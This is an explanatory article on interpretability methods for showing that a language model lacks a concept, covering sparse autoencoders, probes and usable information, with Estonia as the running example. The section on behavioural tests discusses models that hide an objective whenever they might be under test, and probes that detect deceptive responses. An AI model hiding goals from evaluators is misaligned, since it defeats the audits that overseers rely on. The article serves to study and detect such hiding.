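# Auditing a neural network for the absence of a concept: how features split, persist and change across layers

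## Features, layers and the dictionaries auditors search

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, how likely every possible next token is. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, which are set by training rather than by design. Nobody can tell just by reading the weights whether the model has learned a certain fact or aim. Yet auditors sometimes have to judge whether one is absent, for example whether dangerous knowledge is gone after an attempt to remove it, or whether training has left the model without a hidden goal. Test questions are of limited help. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

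So auditors also look at the model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. They search these for a *concept*, a property that a human defines with a rule for which inputs count as instances. The running example is "mentions of Estonia". This concept is harmless, but auditors searching for it face many of the same obstacles as they would in searching for a hidden goal, and researchers have published what they found for it in a small model.

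### What a layer adds to the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as the token's *embedding*, a vector that depends only on which token it is. Each layer then changes it twice. An attention block brings in information from the streams at other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the vector at its own position. To "read" the stream, a block multiplies it by a weight matrix; to "write", it adds its result back. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, Barez and colleagues give layer $\ell$ as

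$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between the two blocks. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The stream at any depth is the embedding $h_0$ plus everything that every block so far has added.

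A direction written early can stay readable because each block adds its output to the stream. Suppose the MLP block of layer 3 adds $a v$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $a$ is the strength of the signal. After layer 10 the stream is $h_{10} = a v + r$, where $r$ is the sum of the embedding and all the other additions. A block that reads along $v$ computes $v \cdot h_{10} = a + v \cdot r$. If $r$ has little component along $v$, the block recovers $a$ almost exactly, even though the layers in between did nothing to pass it on. Elhage and colleagues describe such long-distance links by "virtual weights", the product of an earlier layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix, which measures how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. *Talking Heads* found such links in two language models, which write features into small subspaces of the stream that later layers read.

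Information stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, which does seem to happen. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that they subtract what they read. The stream also has limited room. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. An auditor can expect information to persist but cannot be sure it will. By layer 8, the stream may have lost information that layer 2 wrote, and it will have gained information that was not there at layer 2.

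### Features as directions, and superposition

Using the dot product above assumes that a piece of information lies along a direction. This is the *linear-direction hypothesis*, which most papers call the linear representation hypothesis. A *feature* is a property that the model represents internally, and on this hypothesis each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $w_i$ in activation space. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ on a given input, the activation is $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$ In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a familiar example from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives "queen". Only the step from features to activations is linear. Whether a text mentions Estonia is a complicated function of the text, and the model needs its nonlinear parts to compute it.

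It is an open question how much of a real model fits the hypothesis. The strong version is that every concept has a direction, and the weak version is that only some do. Barez and colleagues support the weak version with evidence that simple linear classifiers, or probes, can read many properties off activations, and that adding a direction to the stream can change a model's output predictably. Against the strong version, they cite algorithmic representations that rely on nonlinear transformations, as well as features spread over several interacting subspaces. They call the hypothesis a useful approximation. An audit that searches only for directions relies on this approximation and will miss a concept that the model encodes in another way.

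An auditor also cannot read features off the individual coordinates of the stream. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it would give a model with identical behaviour, so no coordinate has a meaning of its own. The neurons inside an MLP block are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

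The usual explanation is *superposition*, meaning that the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, some neuron must represent several features, and illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Each colour is a vector of length one, and the three are spread evenly in a plane, so any two have a dot product of $-1/2$. If only red is present, at strength 1, reading along red gives 1, but reading along green or blue gives $-1/2$ instead of 0, an error called *interference*. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this error. But if red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads as $1/2$ instead of 1, and the ReLU cannot correct that.

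Superposition is therefore useful when features are *sparse*, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them at overlapping angles, despite the interference this caused. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of two features in a single dimension. As these features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

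Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Superposition is still the main reason auditors search learned dictionaries rather than neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does pack its features this way, the auditor has a vector $h$ and wants the short list of features that add up to it, without knowing the directions beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a dictionary of candidate directions from a large sample of activations, usually at one layer. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with the symbols slightly simplified, it is

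$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\, \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert \,\Big].$$

The dictionary has $F$ units, called *latents*, and $F$ is its width. Each latent has an encoder vector $e_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which together determine when the latent is active and how strongly. Its activation is $z_i$, and the list of these activations, nearly all of them zero, is the *sparse code*. Each latent also has a decoder direction $d_i$. The decoder multiplies each $d_i$ by $z_i$ and adds the results to a constant vector $c$ to get $\hat{h}$, the reconstruction of $h$.

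Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathbb{E}_h$ denotes the average over the sample. The squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ penalises bad reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The activity term includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without making the code any sparser. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. A Top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.

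The difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the *reconstruction error*, which matters for an audit because it can contain features that the dictionary misses. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

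Many papers, including the one by Templeton and colleagues, call the units of the dictionary "features", but it is more useful for an auditor to distinguish features from latents. A feature belongs to the model, while a latent belongs to a dictionary trained on the model and may or may not correspond to a feature. In the dictionary of 34 million latents, roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, and SAEs only estimate them. An SAE can score well on the usual tests while spreading one feature over several latents. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any.

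### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the network, but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary for a computation. Its encoder and decoder look like those of an SAE, but it uses the input of an MLP block to predict the block's output instead of reconstructing the input. Its latents therefore stand in for the block's neurons. A *per-layer transcoder* does this for a single layer.

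Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the *crosscoder* in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as a preliminary note. A crosscoder multiplies each layer's activation by that layer's own encoder matrix, sums the results across several layers, and computes one shared sparse code $z$ from the sum. A separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's activation from $z$. One latent can therefore have a decoder direction at every layer the crosscoder covers, and those directions may differ. A crosscoder can list a persisting feature once, whereas separate SAEs would list it once per layer.

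A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) has a set of latents for every layer. The latents of layer $\ell$ read the residual stream at that layer only, and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a different decoder direction for each. For example, the predicted MLP output at layer 5 is the sum of what the latents of layers 1 to 5 write there. A feature that the model computes once and uses at many depths then needs only one latent. Using one latent for many layers can also make crosscoders and CLTs misrepresent the model's computation.

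### Splitting with width, specialising with depth

Papers and auditors speak of features "splitting" in two largely unrelated situations. In the strict sense, *feature splitting* happens when someone trains a wider dictionary on the same layer. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million. All three dictionaries decompose the same layer of the same model, so the number of latents grew without any change in the model.

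*Specialisation across layers* is the claim that a broad feature at one layer gives way to narrower ones at later layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for such relations in GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model, using one SAE per layer. A latent at layer 2 was active on the word "evidence" in discussions of court cases, economic causes and scientific data. A related latent at layer 4 was active on evidence in court. Each SAE had a dictionary of 24,576 latents, so a wider dictionary cannot explain the narrower latent.

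Specialisation is still uncertain, because the link between the two latents is statistical and the two dictionaries were trained separately. Retraining an SAE on the same data with a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its latents, according to Barez and colleagues, so a narrow latent at layer 4 may partly result from chance in training. An auditor who compared a narrow dictionary at layer 2 with a wide one at layer 4 would also be unable to tell whether differences came from width or depth. Comparisons should therefore vary only one of the two at a time.

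### Looking for Estonia

Balcells and colleagues report a latent in the layer-2 dictionary of GPT-2 small, number 20513, labelled "mentions of the country Estonia". They relate it to two latents at layer 1. One is labelled as covering locations and countries in the Baltic region, the other as covering place names, especially Estonia, and people connected with legal matters. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, each of the two was active at least 99.9% of the time when the Estonia latent was. The pattern resembles an AND gate, in which the narrow latent is active when both broader ones are. An auditor who searched only layer 1 might find the two broader latents but no clean one for Estonia.

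Finding latent 20513 is evidence that the concept is present, but the label alone is weak evidence. Another model, GPT-3.5, wrote it from the tokens that activated the latent most, and Balcells and colleagues found that some of these labels were wrong. The auditor can test whether the latent activates on new sentences about Estonia and stays at zero on sentences about Latvia, and whether changing it changes what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues ran the second kind of test on a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

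Absence is harder to show than presence, largely because an empty search gives auditors no feature to test. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary. If a search for an Estonia feature comes back empty, the model may lack the feature, or the search may have missed it. The dictionary may have left the feature in its reconstruction error, divided it among several narrower latents, let more specific latents absorb part of it, or expressed it only through a combination of general latents. The model may encode it in some form other than a direction, or only at layers nobody examined. It is also possible that the test inputs never activated the feature, or that the right latent was there under a wrong label.

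## Stating what it means for a model to lack a concept

An auditor who reports that GPT-2 small "has no concept of Estonia" could mean any of five things, and good evidence for one may not support another. Let $X$ be a text from a stated collection, let the label $C$ be 1 if the text mentions Estonia and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the model's activations on $X$ at a given layer.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it | What could support it |
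|---|---|---|---|
| No information | $h$ is statistically independent of $C$ | Any predictor, however complex, that beats guessing on fresh texts | An argument that the input has no bearing on $C$ |
| No readout | No function in a stated family predicts $C$ from $h$ better than guessing | One function in the family that does | Thorough training within the family, on enough labelled texts |
| No latent | No latent in a stated dictionary tracks $C$ to a stated standard | One latent that meets the standard | A check of every latent on labelled texts |
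| No effect | Altering what the model encodes about $C$ changes its output by less than a stated amount | One alteration, specific to $C$, with a larger effect | Many alterations, at several layers, with small effects |
| No restoration | No intervention in a stated class brings $C$ back into use | One success, unless a model that never had $C$ learns it as easily | Repeated failures by people trying hard, with a stated budget |

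The most common readout is a *linear probe*, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$ into a probability. The auditor fits the weights on labelled texts.

Some of these claims imply others. If $h$, taken over all token positions, is independent of $C$, then so is everything computed from $h$. No readout can succeed, no latent can track $C$, and the output cannot vary with $C$, because the later layers compute it from $h$ alone. A no-readout claim about linear probes also covers the latents of a ReLU SAE. Whether such a latent is active is a linear test of $h$, so if no linear test meets the auditor's standard, no latent does. A linear probe may still meet the standard when no latent does, because a dictionary contains only some of the possible directions. No restoration implies no effect, provided that leaving the model unchanged counts as one of the interventions.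 But a concept that has no effect now may still be easy to restore.

Neither "no readout" nor "no effect" implies the other. A probe can read information that the model never uses, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites several earlier studies on this point. Later layers can also use information that a linear probe misses, because they are nonlinear. Even a linear step may be able to use it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) considers representations from which no linear classifier can recover a concept. Under certain assumptions, a two-class linear classifier trained on these representations for another task cannot leak the concept through its predictions, but one with more than two classes can, sometimes completely. The last step of a language model is a linear classifier with many classes, one for each token in the vocabulary.

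### Why the activations keep almost everything

The no-information claim is the strongest of the five about $h$, and for a property of the input it is almost always false. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(C;h) = H(C) - H(C \mid h),$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about $C$, in bits, before anyone sees $h$, and $H(C \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The claim is that $I(C;h) = 0$.

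Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the argument for BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. They started from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about anything else. A model computes $h$ from $X$ alone, so $I(C;h) \le I(C;X)$. They then assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case some function $g$ recovers the sentence from $h$, and applying the inequality again gives

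$$I(C;X) \;\ge\; I(C;h) \;\ge\; I(C;g(h)) = I(C;X).$$

The two ends are equal, so the activations contain exactly as much information about $C$ as the sentence does. For example, if the text determines whether Estonia is mentioned, the activations do too.

Pimentel and colleagues called their assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2. They fixed two different prompts and treated the squared distance between the resulting last-token activations as a function of the model's weights.

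1. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the distance is too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. For example, one attention head can copy the first token at which they differ.
3. Random initialisation from a Gaussian, or from any other distribution with a density, lands on a set without volume with probability zero.
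4. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend regions of weight space but almost never flattens one that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore does not move the weights into the bad set.

There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so with probability one they all get different activations. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context, a finite number of training steps, step sizes between 0 and 1, and analytic activation functions such as GELU, which excludes the plain ReLU. Someone could still build a counterexample by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

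The proof assumes real numbers, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also tested for collisions, where two prompts produce the same last-token activations. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none in any model or layer they tested. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations of GPT-2 small at a single layer. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports a modest number of collisions when activations are rounded to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers, and none at 8 bits. A few collisions among many prompts would barely lower $I(C;h)$.

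The theorem also holds before training, so this kind of information is a poor guide to what a model knows. A network with random weights has learned nothing about Estonia, but it almost surely carries complete information about whether its input mentions Estonia. The same is true of facts. The correct answer to "What is the capital of Estonia?" is a fixed function of the question, so in this sense a model's activations determine the answer even if the model never learned it.

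This argument has a few exceptions. In a decoder-only model, the activations at one position depend only on the text up to that position, so those at a token before the first mention of Estonia need not carry the label. Some labels also depend on things the text does not settle, such as whether its writer has been to Estonia, and then the activations can hold no more information about the label than the text does. A hidden goal does not fit the set-up directly, because whether a given model has the goal does not change from text to text. The auditor has to turn it into a label that varies between texts, such as whether the goal would favour a different reply to a given prompt. If the prompt settles that label, the argument applies again.

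A failed probe also cannot show that the activations contain no information about the concept. A probe's performance gives only a lower bound on $I(C;h)$, so the true value may be above zero even when the probe does no better than guessing. When Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT encodes about parts of speech, their estimates were no higher than those for context-free word vectors in six of eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information than those vectors, and the researchers attributed the result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

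The no-effect claim has a similar problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from activations to the model's output probabilities. If the extension holds, replacing "Estonia" with "Latvia" in any model's prompt almost surely changes those probabilities at least slightly. An auditor can instead claim that the change is small, but has to specify a bound on its size.

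### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted rather than how much there is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition. It starts from a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor $f$ turns an activation $h$ into a probability $f[h](C)$ for each value of the label. With $\varnothing$ standing for no activation at all,

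$$H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](C)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(h \to C) = H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid h).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid h)$ is the lowest average log loss that predictors in the family $\mathcal V$ can approach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(C \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when the predictor must give one fixed answer to every text. The usable information $I_{\mathcal V}$ is how much seeing $h$ lowers this loss. Xu and colleagues also require that the family allow predictors to ignore $h$, so $I_{\mathcal V}$ cannot be negative. $I_{\mathcal V}$ is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear probes, $I_{\mathcal V} = 0$ is a no-readout claim.

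An auditor can support this kind of claim with evidence. For simple families of predictors, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the difference between the usable information estimated from a sample and its true value. For linear predictors of limited size, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled texts, so quadrupling that number halves the bound.

XOR, or "exactly one of the two", is the smallest example of a concept that is absent for one family and present for another. Suppose the activation consists of two independent fair bits, $h = (a, b)$, and $C$ is 1 when they differ. In this table, the two columns just before $C$ show the outputs of two ReLU neurons.

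| $a$ | $b$ | $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $C = n_1 - 2n_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two bits determine $C$, so the total information is 1 bit. The average activation is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ both when $C = 0$ and when $C = 1$. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts, proves that when these averages are equal, no linear predictor improves on the best constant guess, for log loss or any other loss that is convex in the prediction. Linear usable information is therefore 0 bits, while a network with two hidden neurons can recover the full bit.

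The measure of success matters as well as the family. The rule "answer 1 if $a + b > \tfrac12$" is linear and gets three of the four cases right, even though no linear probe lowers the expected log loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that equal averages do not guarantee that every linear score has chance-level AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones. A no-readout claim therefore has to specify its measure, and it implies a no-latent claim only if both use the same one.

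### More usable information at later layers

Suppose the next MLP block contains the two neurons in the table and writes $n_1 - 2n_2$ to the residual stream along a new direction. The stream becomes $(a, b, C)$, and a linear probe can read off the label. Linear usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, while the total has stayed at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this kind of processing to decrypting a message, which makes its contents far easier to use without adding to them.

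A dictionary trained on that later layer might well have a latent for $C$ where an earlier one had none. So a "new" feature at layer 12 may only be old information in a more convenient form. Attention may also have brought the information from another token position, in which case the stream as a whole already contained it. The Estonia latent that Balcells and colleagues found at layer 2 of GPT-2 small fits this description, because the token embeddings already determined whether the text mentioned Estonia.

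Something close to XOR occurs in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one, and concludes that any internal board did not have a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Colour is an XOR-like combination of ownership and turn, because a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move.

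| Probe | Accuracy at the first layer probed | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe for disc colour would have led an auditor to report that the model's representation of the board was weak or missing, while a probe for ownership would have found a nearly perfect one. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. This representation also affected the model's output. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's directions to change a disc's owner, the model's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024)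 notes the same difference between probes in earlier studies of chess models, where linear probes worked for "mine" and "yours" but failed for white and black.

Accuracy for ownership rose fairly steadily with depth, and language models show similar curves. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes linear probes that predict how many tokens Qwen3-4B still has to write when it answers maths problems. The error was high at early layers, fell mainly in the middle third of the network and then levelled off. A search confined to early layers could therefore support the claim that a concept has no readout, even though one exists a few layers later.

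A probe can also score low because of the texts it is tested on. Garg proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score achievable from simple properties of the input, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the whole input. He trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, a task that requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. When he changed the kind of data, a probe's score for a key statistic dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 (as a share of variance explained), but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score was not evidence that the model had partly lost the statistic. An auditor who uses different texts before and after trying to remove a concept could mistake a lower ceiling for the loss of the concept.

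### Behavioural tests and internal access

Many auditors rely on tests of behaviour and do not look at activations. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests cannot establish the absence of a hidden objective, although laws and policies increasingly call for evidence of that absence. A model that suppresses a hidden objective whenever it might be under test produces the same test record as a model that never had one, so an auditor cannot use the record to distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for other purposes, such as putting limits on bias.

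Strictly, the argument holds only for a model that hides perfectly. If a model revealed what it was hiding in 1% of tests, it would be about 150 times less likely to pass 500 independent tests without a slip than a model that hides nothing, so a clean record would be strong evidence against hiding. But the auditor can't estimate the slip rate from a clean record. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by behavioural means alone.

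Their remedy is to give outside auditors access to model internals for three kinds of evidence: linear probes, *activation patching* (changing internal activations to see which components a behaviour depends on), and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They cite one study in which linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-positive rate, and another in which teams with interpretability tools did markedly better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. They do not think interpretability is mature enough to close the gap on its own.

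The XOR example suggests that immaturity is only part of the problem. A linear probe gives the same null result on activations that encode $C$ as an XOR and on activations unrelated to $C$. Behavioural tests can also fail to distinguish a hidden property from an absent one. More powerful probes will detect the XOR. But as the family of probes grows, it approaches the situation that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, in which some function recovers any property of the input even from a random network, so a probe's success no longer shows that the model has learned anything.

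Internal access still narrows the gap considerably. A model that behaves differently under test has to compute in its activations whether it is under test, and an auditor can look for that computation and interfere with it. Probes and interventions, as well as behavioural tests, would all have to miss a hidden objective. However, the successful probes learned from labelled examples of deception, and an auditor who does not know what a hidden goal looks like has no such examples. The pilot scheme that Seth and Sankarapu propose avoids this difficulty by certifying positive claims, such as that a model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons, rather than the absence of a goal.

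They acknowledge that internal evidence might be as fragile as behavioural evidence, but argue that agreement between three separate methods is worth more than any one alone. This is right as long as the methods fail for different reasons. A concept encoded the way Othello-GPT encodes colour could escape both a linear probe and a before-and-after comparison that follows the probe's direction. Patching does not depend on a linear direction, but it needs some behaviour to measure, and a hidden goal may produce none during the test.

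## Searching one layer and finding nothing

Suppose an auditor wants to report that no latent in a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small tracks mentions of Estonia. The auditor gathers labelled texts, ranks the latents, tests the best ones on new texts, and trains a linear probe for comparison. If the search finds no such latent, the dictionary may be the cause, and the auditor has to rule that out before drawing conclusions about the model.

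### Running the search

The auditor needs texts that mention Estonia and *matched negatives*, which have the same topics, lengths and formats but don't mention it, such as the same sentences about Latvia. Without matching, the search can turn up a latent for some accidental difference. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for latents that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, as only the harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar problem in a collection of texts by humans and by ChatGPT. One latent told the two apart fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation, because ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often.

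To rank the latents, Kantamneni and colleagues give latent $i$ the score

$$s_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} z_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} z_i(x) \,\right|,$$

where $P$ is the set of positive texts, $N$ is the set of negatives, and $z_i(x)$ is the latent's activation at the last token of text $x$. A latent for Estonia could be active on the country's name and silent by the end of the sentence, so the auditor should also try each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. The score favours latents with large activations, and a weak but precise one may rank low. It is good enough for a shortlist, but a claim about the whole dictionary requires a check of every latent.

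The best of 100,000 latents on one set of texts will score well partly by luck, so the auditor tests it on held-out texts. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The held-out texts should also vary in form. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts, which fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase, so an auditor with only French texts would have missed it. Searching for latents by label cannot replace these tests. In the same study, the latent that best picked out Italian examples scored 0.989, but its automatic label described names of researchers and scientific authors.

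Finally, the auditor trains a linear probe on the same activations. If a latent of a ReLU SAE detects the concept and the probe doesn't, the probe probably had too few training texts, since the latent's encoder vector would have worked as the probe's weights. If the probe detects the concept and no latent does, the concept can be read linearly from the activations but the SAE's dictionary lacks a latent for it, so the auditor cannot report it as missing from the model.

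Smith and colleagues ran into this case with harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A linear probe scored above 0.999 even on unfamiliar datasets with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. No single latent fit even the training texts. Combinations of about 20 latents fit them but did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar datasets. Smith and colleagues are unsure why. The dictionary may have missed a feature for harmful intent or learned it badly. Or the model may have no single feature for it, and the probe may add up many related ones. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for harmful intent.

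### Probes against latents on many tasks

The result for harmful intent is consistent with results for other concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They trained five standard kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, along with SAE probes that could use only the 16 or 128 top-ranked latents. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, without using the test data. They chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

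The researchers expected latents to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful units should be less likely to pick up misleading patterns. But SAE probes did no better on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this project, describes how SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline.

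Kantamneni and colleagues do not reject SAEs altogether on this evidence. They concede that poor probing scores do not prove the latents wrong, since even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. But for an auditor who can name the concept and label examples of it, a probe is more sensitive than a search of the SAE's dictionary. Finding no matching latent adds little evidence of absence if a probe has already failed, and it cannot outweigh the result of a probe that succeeded.

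### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

A concept can lack a latent because it was rare in the dictionary's training data. Templeton and colleagues studied this in 2024 with a "completeness analysis". They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. They found latents for about 60% of the London boroughs this way, although the model could name dozens of streets in many of the boroughs.

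They then took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts almost always had their own latent, and rare ones mostly did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that are ever active). For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, this threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. The details of making a particular pathogen are presumably rare in ordinary text, so an auditor should not expect a general-purpose dictionary to have a latent for each.

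The analysis may have understated coverage because it looked at only five latents per prompt. In another experiment in the same work, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A latent for California was among those that most affected the answer, but it ranked only 97th by activation. Some boroughs may likewise have had latents further down the ranking. Templeton and colleagues also warn that several general latents can together specify a concept, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City. The SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's own, so the researchers could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a latent because there were too few examples of it in the SAEs' data or in the model's.

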